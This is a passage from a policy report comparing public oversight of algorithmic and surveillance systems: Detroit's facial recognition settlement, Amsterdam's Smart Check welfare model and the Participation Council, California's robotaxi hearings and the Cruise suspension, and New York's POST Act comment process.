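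The settlement closed most of the gap that the board's staff pointed out in 2019. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires police to follow a policy that the board had approved four weeks earlier. Police later told the board that they had developed the policy with the ACLU, which in 2019 urged the board to reject facial recognition altogether.

### Hearings and lawsuits compared

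The number of searches is the best available measure of what changed.

| Period | Facial recognition searches |
|---|---|
| Two years to mid-2019 | About 500 |
| 2023 | About 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Detroit police used facial recognition software about 250 times a year before the 2019 policy and about 100 times in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from the department's statement, which BridgeDetroit reported in April 2026, that its use fell 91 percent between 2023 and 2025. The limit on which crimes police can use the software to investigate probably explains part of the drop from 250 to 100, but the department may not have counted searches the same way in both periods.

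The drop after 2023 was steeper. The settlement is the most likely cause, because police must now gather independent evidence before a match can lead to a lineup or an arrest, which makes a search less useful. How much of the drop it caused is uncertain, because the revision police drafted in 2023 may have discouraged some searches before the settlement took effect, and violent crime was also falling, though by far less than 91 percent.

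Lawsuits seem to have changed police practice more than hearings did, but they took much longer and began only after police had arrested innocent people. Williams filed his suit in 2021 and settled three years later, whereas the 2019 hearings produced new rules in one summer. The settlement also depended partly on the hearings, since it built on a policy that the board had forced police to write down.

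Although the ShotSpotter residents proved that the city had broken its own law, they had no clear remedy. Williams could show a personal injury for which a court might award damages, and two other people with similar stories had also sued. An ordinance like Oakland's, which lets residents sue for damages, might have given the ShotSpotter residents more bargaining power.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated the policy in 2025, but this is the department's own count. Craig could not say in 2019 how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, and the department still had no figures in 2026. The court's power to enforce the settlement ends in about mid-2028. After that, police will need approval from the board and the mayor to loosen the rules, but not from a judge.

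## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam measured the results of its system much more closely than Detroit did. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an official advisory board of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to drop the project. The city tested the model on real applicants in 2023 and dropped the project after seeing the results, 20 months after the council's advice.

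Three newsrooms investigated the project together. Their main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests behind it. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals.

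### What Dutch law requires

Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, requires each city council to pass an ordinance on how people affected by the act can take part in carrying it out. They must be able to give early advice on policy proposals, whether or not the city has asked for it. The city must also give them support and information and meet with them regularly, according to the notes to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

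Amsterdam met this duty at the time through the Participation Council. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the council had up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients and the rest for groups that represent them, including unions. Members met the head of the welfare department every two months and the responsible alderman twice a year. The ordinance also barred the city from penalizing recipients for serving, which mattered because they depended on the department they were criticizing.

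The mayor and aldermen, who run the city, had to "expressly" weigh the Participation Council's advice when making decisions. They did not have to follow it, wait for it beyond a deadline of four to eight weeks, or explain in writing why they disagreed. Unlike San Diego's and Oakland's laws, the ordinance did not require the elected city council to approve a new system. Under the ordinance, the Participation Council's two purposes were to monitor the quality of the service and to build support for how the city carried out the law. Regioplan's *Onderzoek cliëntenparticipatie* (2023), a study for the national social affairs ministry, found that administrators and policy advisers used this kind of participation mainly to build support and did not expect it to lead directly to changes.

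### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look over every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was supposed to take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

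The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that lets people see how each piece of information affects the result. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness* in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third decided on the application, so flagged applicants did not automatically lose anything.

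The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of some groups, the model could reproduce that bias. The training cases were also unlike ordinary applications, because more than half were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. It also had to decide what a fair result would be. Different measures of fairness can give opposite results, as Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show.

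| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | How often is a flag wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

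On three of these measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Part of the reason is that about 47 percent of the Dutch cases and 60 percent of the others were labeled "investigation-worthy" in the data, as calculated from the table. The false positive rate equals the share of people flagged, times the false discovery rate, divided by the share with nothing to investigate. If that last share differs between two groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot score the same for both on all three other measures.

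Amsterdam chose the false positive share because needless investigations were the harm it most wanted to spread evenly across groups. That is reasonable, but someone who cares more about whether a flag is equally likely to be correct for every group would have chosen a different measure.

### Correcting the first model

In May 2022 the city examined how the model handled real applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Nationality was not among its 15 features, so other features probably served as proxies for it.

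The city then reweighted the training data. It counted Western applicants more heavily and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else widened.

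### What the Participation Council objected to

City staff first presented the project to the Participation Council in the fall of 2021, before the testing on recent applications. They explained the model's purpose, its data and the checks for bias, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. Unlike San Diego's privacy board, the council got a fairly full explanation, more than a year before the model affected anyone.

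It was still against the idea. Its letter of March 2022 made three objections, according to a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site:

- Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model.
- Processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

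According to the letter, about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That roughly fits the city's numbers, since caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people and more than half of investigations found nothing. The city could fairly reply that if fraud is rare, more accurate screening would spare more innocent people, but it had not yet shown that Smart Check was more accurate.

The development team reduced the number of variables, dropped those it thought might discriminate, including age, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It continued the project, and the Participation Council stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

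Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have supported Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told reporters, and he thought they feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that they had "distrusted it from the start". De Koning was probably right that no redesign would have won them over, but removing variables did not address the argument about proportionality, which does not depend on emotion.

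The complaint about democratic control also proved justified. City council members learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot. The city's pages date the pilot from April to July or August, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August.

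Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
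| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

Lighthouse also found that the pilot model was more likely to wrongly flag parents. The city had not checked for that.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, because the training data contained a far higher share of problem cases than real applications do. This may explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since 1,600 applications would not have produced many wrongful flags in any one group.

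The city's summary is more favorable to the model, reporting that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more convincing on performance because it includes the totals supplied by the city, whereas the city's summary gives no numbers. But Lighthouse's data had flaws too, as the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. According to both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

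The Algorithm Register does not include this. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still contains the city's claim from before the pilot that it judges applications better than staff do.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The formal reason was that the city could not be sure it could prevent unintended discrimination. Groot Wassink later said that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to object. The council endorsed the decision in April 2024.

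The Participation Council's advice does not explain why the city dropped the model when it did. The city had already gone ahead against that advice, and it had planned to decide after the pilot whether the new method worked better. If the results had been good, it would probably have kept the model. The advice did change which variables the model used, and according to the city's summary, the city council's eventual concerns echoed it. But that similarity does not show that the advice persuaded the city council.

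In early November, weeks before the announcement, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been reviewing the city's AI systems, also recommended ending Smart Check. He argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Like the Participation Council, he had no power to stop the project, and the city had continued after he criticized it earlier that year. The pilot results had changed since then, so they are the more likely reason the city ended it.

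The results alone were not damning, however, because caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, and the city went back to using caseworkers. The pilot team wanted about another year to improve the model, and the childcare benefits scandal probably explains why Groot Wassink did not agree. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. A Dutch court had also struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020, although van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, judged the ruling's immediate effects to be limited.

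According to Trouw, the newspaper in the joint investigation, Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating such disasters. So the city required proof that Smart Check did not discriminate, which it did not require of its caseworkers. Outside scrutiny may have added to the pressure, since Lighthouse had asked for the model's code in January 2023, before the pilot, and officials knew that journalists might publish what they found.

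The memory of a scandal does not stop a system by itself. On December 5, 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the national benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm on parents who receive childcare benefit, despite sharp criticism from the national audit office. That algorithm is meant to find parents who need help, so it is not directly comparable to Amsterdam's, but its continued use suggests that Amsterdam's test results made a difference.

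The city also gave up little by making this decision. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, and nobody depended on the model yet. Milwaukee's police chief was in a similar position when he banned facial recognition.

### Objecting to the design or to the whole idea

In a single letter, the Participation Council objected both to the system's design and to the city scoring welfare applicants at all. The city responded mainly to the design objections. Engineers can address those, for example by removing year of birth if it is an unfair input, but they cannot settle whether the city should score applicants.

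De Zwart thought the design could never be fixed. Reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants as a whole while leaving it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighborhoods, and nobody can check every combination. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by what others did in the past. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that reviews such systems for the government, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

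The best argument against rejecting the model outright is that the alternative was biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that ending the pilot meant choosing the old process and its bias. Van der Vliet did not deny that bias, and the Participation Council had "always said" that the existing process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A consultation about how to build Smart Check gave them little chance to replace it with those ideas.

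So the applicants were rid of the model but still faced a screening process that the city knew was biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

The reason for stopping also affects how long the decision is likely to last. A city that stops because of poor results can try again with a better model, while one that rejects the practice itself has less reason to. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare adviser, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again, but also that it was perhaps "not yet" the time for it. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on government risk profiling and for agencies to stop using it in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

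### What happened to the Participation Council

In December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The city council agreed in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the abolition to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. Nothing suggests that this was punishment for opposing Smart Check, which the city had just given up. But the Participation Council no longer existed when the city council voted on the model in April.

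For about a year Amsterdam had no ordinance of the kind Article 47 requires, though it said it would consult organizations that represent recipients. In January 2025 it set up a smaller Advisory Council with six to twelve members. City staff now have to explain policy questions to the members and write up their advice as the members want it, which could help volunteers who have to assess a complicated model. The city bars former members of the Participation Council from joining, on the grounds that seats should rotate, but this also excludes the people who had studied Smart Check.

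In October 2025 the city opened the Advisory Council to people who are not recipients but have relevant expertise or contacts, while aiming to keep at least six seats for recipients and their organizations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The duty to listen remains weak, because the mayor and aldermen must weigh the advice but can still act against it.

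## California's hearing on robotaxis in San Francisco

In 2023 San Francisco, much like Amsterdam's Participation Council, could object to a system but could not decide whether it was deployed. On August 10 a state commission heard more than six hours of public comment about two driverless taxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, then let both expand. The city's fire chief, its transit agency and its entire Board of Supervisors had opposed the expansion. Eleven weeks later a different state agency took Cruise's driverless cars off the road after one of them dragged an injured woman along a street.

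### Who licenses a driverless taxi

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. It issues permits for testing and deployment, and approves the streets, hours, speeds and weather conditions for driving. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose five members the governor appoints, licenses companies to carry passengers. A company needs permission from both to run a driverless taxi service. Cities can enforce traffic laws but have no vote on either permit.

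The commission's 2020 rules require a company to file a passenger safety plan explaining, for example, how riders can reach a human and how the company handles dangerous situations. The commission checks that the plan is complete and reasonable, but it has set no minimum standard for the cars' past performance.

The August vote was narrower than much of the public debate about it. According to the press release (CPUC, 2023), Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any time, and could charge for them in some areas at night. Waymo could also give free driverless rides across the city but could charge only for rides with a safety driver. The companies were asking to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. Prashanthi Rao Raman, a Cruise vice president, told commissioners that they were not voting on the number of cars, because the DMV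 had already allowed Cruise to expand fully (*CPUC's Reporters' Transcript (2023)*).

That was legally correct, but fares give a company a reason to add cars. Cruise had permission for 303 cars in the city, and its chief executive had just told investors that San Francisco could handle "several thousand".

### What the city knew

The companies applied in December 2022. San Francisco's transportation agencies and its disability office filed a joint protest in early 2023, after the commission's staff gave them about four extra weeks. They wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, to let fleets grow only in steps, and to publish data on the cars' performance at least 30 days before any expansion.

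Their evidence came mostly from people who had called 911. Callers reported 92 unplanned stops between late May and the end of 2022, most by Cruise cars. By August 2023 the city had logged almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars, which it believed were a fraction of the total. The fire department had filed about 55 reports, most since April, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. Cars had driven through emergency tape, blocked firehouse driveways and run over a fire hose.

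The companies knew far more than the city did. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a slide presentation by city officials for the commission, shows Cruise's answers to federal regulators with the figures redacted. The city could not tell whether Waymo appeared in fewer complaints because its cars drove better or because they drove less.

In answer to a question from commissioners at a public meeting on August 7, Raman said that Cruise staff had needed to retrieve stuck cars 177 times between January 1 and July 18, or almost once a day. The rate was about one retrieval per 11,500 miles and had improved to one per 30,000 miles in June. As in Milwaukee, a direct question in public brought out information that the critics had lacked. But the vote was three days away, and the period for written comments had ended in May.

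Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told commissioners that her crews could not watch a driverless car while raising ladders. The city noted in its slides that a fire can double in size in a minute. Waymo replied that it had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars. The city thought training them was the wrong remedy because the cars and the companies' remote staff needed to improve.

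### The case for letting the cars expand

Cruise said its cars had driven more than 3 million miles, with 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions and 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. If those figures were right, each month of delay meant more crashes. But the figures came from Cruise itself, and Commissioner John Reynolds, who supported the expansion, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

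Disabled riders' argument for robotaxis was about access to transport rather than crash statistics. Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion* (2023) reports that more than a dozen community groups, including San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, urged the commission to approve Waymo's permit. Blind people cannot choose to drive themselves, and a driverless car has no driver to turn away a passenger with a guide dog. The decision directly affected these riders, and the existing taxi service was part of the problem for them.

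Disabled people did not all agree. DREDF (2023), a disability rights legal group, asked the commission to postpone the vote. The city's disability office had joined the protest. The commission acknowledged that cars that stop more than 18 inches from the curb are harder for some passengers to use.

### Letters and testimony

The written record strongly favored the companies. Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support and Waymo's drew 38, and each drew one protest and two letters of concern. When the commission published its draft decisions in May, 27 of the 30 comments on Cruise supported approval, including one from Cruise itself.

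These totals are weak evidence of opinion in the city. One protest from San Francisco's agencies, which answer to an elected government, counted the same as a letter from a trade association. *Advocacy Opportunity to Ride in Autonomous Vehicle in San Francisco August 10*, an email forwarded to a mailing list for blind Californians, gave supporters a script with blanks for the speaker's name, neighborhood and reasons. Campaigners in Milwaukee circulated scripts too, and people who use them may still be sincere.

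The commission postponed the vote twice that summer. SFist (2023), a local news site, attributed the delays to complaints from police and firefighters. On August 10, at least 150 people signed up to speak in person and another 80 remotely. Company supporters in yellow "Safety for All" shirts filled much of the auditorium, Mission Local reported. Two union locals that had just signed labor agreements with Cruise spoke in favor, while the Teamsters and the California Labor Federation were among the many labor groups opposed. After six and a half hours, opponents seemed to have "a slight edge", Hawkins wrote in *Robotaxis score a huge victory in California with approval to operate 24/7*.

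The commission approved both applications 3–1, with one member absent. Genevieve Shiroma voted no after asking her colleagues to wait until November 1 so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted yes, had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. His vote was legal because the law barred him from voting on Cruise's business for only one year, but several speakers objected to it.

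### How the commission answered the objections

The commission adopted a resolution for each company, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) for Cruise and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) for Waymo. Staff had decided that the city's filing did not qualify as a protest, because the commission's rules do not allow protests that reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy. They treated it as a "response" but still discussed its arguments.

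| Objection | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Expand in steps and limit hours, areas and fleets | The DMV has approved the whole city at all hours, and the commission will not change that or cap the fleet |
| Cars block buses and emergency crews | This is "concerning", but the 2020 rules set no performance threshold |
| The companies' data are secret | The companies followed the procedure for claiming confidentiality, and the commission will consider those claims later |
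| Injury crash rates look higher than those of human drivers | The data cover too few miles and ignore who was at fault |
| Cities should have permitting power | State law gives that power to the commission, which will not delegate it |
| The expansion needs an environmental review | It is too early, because the expansion will generate the data for one |

The reply on crash rates was strong. The city had used four crashes in about 790,000 miles of Cruise driving to project a rate per 100 million miles. In three of those crashes, another vehicle or a cyclist had hit the Cruise car from behind. A safety driver was aboard in three of the four.

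But such limited data could not prove that the cars were safe either, and the commission still described Cruise's record as good. It wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. Yet an appendix to the same resolution includes a June 2022 crash between a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota, after which people from both cars received medical treatment. Cruise said the Toyota had been speeding. San Francisco's transit agency had already told the commission that its conclusion about Cruise's safety "lacks foundation" (SFMTA).

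The commission's reply on blocked emergency crews was weaker. It dismissed the city's reports as "anecdotes" that were not "sufficiently robust", but the companies held the better data, and only state and federal regulators could demand it. The commission had begun work on new reporting rules in May, two weeks after publishing the draft decisions. It could have finished those rules before making its final decisions, as the city asked.

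Alice Reynolds, the commission's president, argued that it had to decide within "the proper scope of our authority". Her argument has some merit, since the companies had met the requirements the commission set in 2020, and changing them at the last minute would have been unfair. However, the commission also wrote that it could modify, suspend or revoke any permit it issued. It could have added conditions but chose not to. The city's objections led to two postponements, a special meeting and a promise of future rules, but no limits on the cars.

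### What stopped Cruise

The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. On August 16 the city asked the commission to suspend Waymo's new authorization while it reconsidered (City and County of San Francisco (2023)). The city later asked for a rehearing on Cruise as well. On August 17 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger was hurt.

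The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet in half, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while the DMV investigated. Cruise agreed. The commission had refused to cap fleets eight days earlier.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

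On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise met with DMV officials the day after the crash and showed them video only up to the car's first stop. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

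Cruise insisted it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

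The suspension also ended Cruise's driverless taxi service, because when a company loses its DMV permit, the utilities commission's rules suspend its authorization automatically, without a vote.

### Why a crash did what the hearing had not

The city had taken its safety evidence to the commission, which considered vehicle safety the DMV's job and deferred to it on where, when and how many cars could drive. The DMV was responsible for deciding whether to suspend a company's permit. It could do so if it judged the company's cars unsafe, without first holding a hearing or proving that the company's paperwork was incomplete.

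The evidence was also different. In August the city was predicting harm from a pattern of near misses, but by October a woman had been seriously injured and there was a video. The allegation that Cruise had hidden part of the video may have mattered as much as the crash, because the DMV depends on companies to report honestly. If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the DMV might have settled for another fleet cut or a software fix.

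A different decision in August probably would not have prevented the crash. Cruise was already allowed to run driverless cars anywhere in the city at any hour, as long as the rides were free, and the car that hit the woman had no passenger. The limits on fleet size and operating area that the city had requested might have reduced the risk, but only if they had applied to all of Cruise's driving.

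The hearing may still have had some influence. The fire department's complaints had been in the news for weeks when the Cruise car hit the fire truck, which may be why the DMV took only a day to respond. But the crash alone was enough reason for the DMV to act, so it is hard to tell how much the hearing contributed.

### Waymo's expansion and the demand for local control

Waymo faced the same objections at the same hearing but kept its permits. In January 2024 it asked to carry paying passengers in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. The Los Angeles transportation department, San Mateo County, the City of South San Francisco and others protested. The commission received 81 supportive responses, and its staff approved the expansion on March 1 (CPUC, 2024).

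California eventually acted on some of San Francisco's complaints. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, took effect in July 2026. It lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and requires companies to move their cars out of an area when emergency officials order it. San Francisco had asked in 2023 for faster exclusion zones around emergencies. A separate bill to let cities regulate robotaxis failed in the legislature in 2024.

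Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and incidents still prompt the strictest limits on it. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had already halted them in California once that year over safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

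This way of regulating is fast and targets problems that have already happened, but people on the road bear the risk until something goes wrong. Local officials see only part of the record and have to persuade the state to act on it. In July 2026, after July 4 traffic jams and malfunctions during power outages, San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

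In September San Diego's council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Two months later it voted to shut off the city's license plate readers, which it could do because it had authority over the police department, but it had no such authority over Waymo. Local transportation officials repeated the request for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Cities also lack authority when a state overrides local review of data centers.

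Elsewhere, elected bodies have had more say. New York still requires a human driver, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the state legislature. Since the plan needed legislators' votes, taxi drivers did not have to prove that the cars were dangerous.

After a public hearing in September 2026, the Minneapolis City Council took up its own condition on robotaxis, an ordinance that would require a paid, licensed driver to monitor each one. The mayor criticized the measure and could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). The rule would allow robotaxis but remove most of the savings from having no driver, which could keep companies away.

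## Agencies that consult the public and then decide for themselves

The California commission that let robotaxis expand was ruling on cars run by others. But in New York City, the police department that wants a surveillance technology collects the public's comments on it, decides which ones matter and writes the final policy itself. Federal agencies do much the same when they consult people about their own use of AI.

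### What New York's law requires

The New York City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in June 2020. The act requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to describe its surveillance technology publicly, as the ACLU's model bill would, but it doesn't require the council vote that the model bill includes. The process for a new technology has three steps.

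1. Police post a draft policy at least 90 days before they start using the technology. This one document serves as both the impact report and the use policy. It covers ten subjects, including what the technology can do, who may use it, how long police keep the data and who else can see them.
2. The public has 45 days to comment.
3. The police commissioner considers the comments and posts a final policy within another 45 days.

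After that, police can use the technology regardless of the public comments. The act also required the city's Department of Investigation, which has an inspector general for the police, to audit every year whether police follow their policies.

The first audit, the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), compared the act with surveillance laws elsewhere. New York's was the only one that required neither community input nor a legislative decision on which technologies police choose and how they use them. It also required less detail. Seattle's report on its police license plate readers, for example, runs to 353 pages and names the outside agencies that can get the data.

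The POST Act is also weaker than New York's own rules for other city agencies. Unlike the act, those rules require an agency that wants to adopt an ordinary regulation to advertise the comment period, put the comments on the public record, and consider rules that members of the public propose.

### The 7,819 comments

In January 2021 police posted 36 draft policies for technologies they already used, without issuing a press release. They received 7,819 comments before the comment period closed on February 25.

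Police classified 7,392 of these comments, about 95 percent, as potential spam. They told the inspector general that the rest were identical because people had sent them through a form on the websites of two advocacy groups, Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.). Three police lawyers read the comments and decided what to change.

The police may have been right about the spam, and form letters are common in these disputes, as the scripts in Milwaukee and San Francisco showed. But nobody outside the department could check, because the act does not require police to publish the comments. The claim that all the genuine comments were identical is also hard to reconcile with the detailed joint comments that a coalition of advocates and academics published the day before the deadline, though the coalition may have sent them in some other way.

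Even if every genuine comment was a form letter, the lawyers still had to answer the argument in it, because copying a good objection does not weaken it.

### What the comments changed

Each final policy opens with a table of the changes police made to the draft. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2021) lists seven changes, six of which correct grammar or add or clarify language, for example on data security and record-keeping laws.

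The seventh concerns the draft's statement that the facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. That was almost certainly wrong, because developers train this kind of software on large collections of photos. Commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term. In response, police deleted the statement without defining the terms or saying what the software does use. They made the same deletion, for the same stated reason, in NYPD's *Iris Recognition* (2021) and *Body Worn Cameras* (2021).

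The comments got a misleading sentence removed, but the public learned less from the final policy than it would have from an honest correction. The inspector general found that the deletion was legal but had made people more suspicious.

The NYPD gives a more favorable account on its web page about the law, *POST Act*. It says it strengthened the policies by adding information on capabilities and rules of use, clarifying when officers need a court's permission, and explaining how long it keeps data. Those changes help readers understand police practices, but the NYPD doesn't describe any of the changes it lists for facial recognition as a new limit on police.

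New York's final policy lets officers search for anyone they have a basis to believe has committed any crime, whereas Detroit's 2019 policy limited searches to a short list of mostly violent crimes. The obvious difference between the cities is that Detroit's police needed approval from their board, while New York's police needed no approval, although the threat of a council ban also put pressure on Detroit's police.

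### How new technologies skipped the comment period

The 90-day notice applies only to new technologies, and police decided what counted as new. They often put several tools under one policy and treated a later tool as part of the group.

One example is Digidog, a four-legged robot with cameras and microphones. Police covered it under their policy on "situational awareness cameras", which did not mention that it could walk. The public comment period closed in February 2021 without stopping the tests, which continued until April, when Mayor de Blasio's administration dropped the robot after a public backlash.

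In April 2023 the next mayor, Eric Adams, announced Digidog's return and introduced K5, a security robot for a subway station, and StarChase, which fires GPS tags at fleeing cars. City & State New York (2023) pointed out that police could start using them at once, without the 90 days of notice. On the same day, police posted five short addenda to existing policies. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general that the law required new policies and a chance for the public to comment.

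The inspector general agreed only in part. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), Digidog needed its own policy, but an addendum was enough for K5, StarChase and two new phone apps because they enhanced technology that police already had. However, the addenda left out information the act requires, such as K5's effects on health and safety.

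An addendum involves no waiting period or public comments. The critics were therefore wrong about part of the law, but they were right that a robot could begin patrolling a subway station before anyone had a formal chance to object. Police retired K5 in February 2024, after the pilot.

### What the inspector general found

The 2022 audit was supposed to check whether police were following their policies. The inspector general gave up on that because most of the policies were too vague to check. Police had reused the same wording throughout:

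- In 33 of the 36 policies, police wrote that they knew of no health and safety issues. They told the inspector general that they had done no new research on the question.
- None of the policies named the outside agencies that could get the data.
- All 36 promised to reduce "the risk of impartial and biased law enforcement". Police presumably meant "partial", and neither the lawyers nor the comment period had fixed it.

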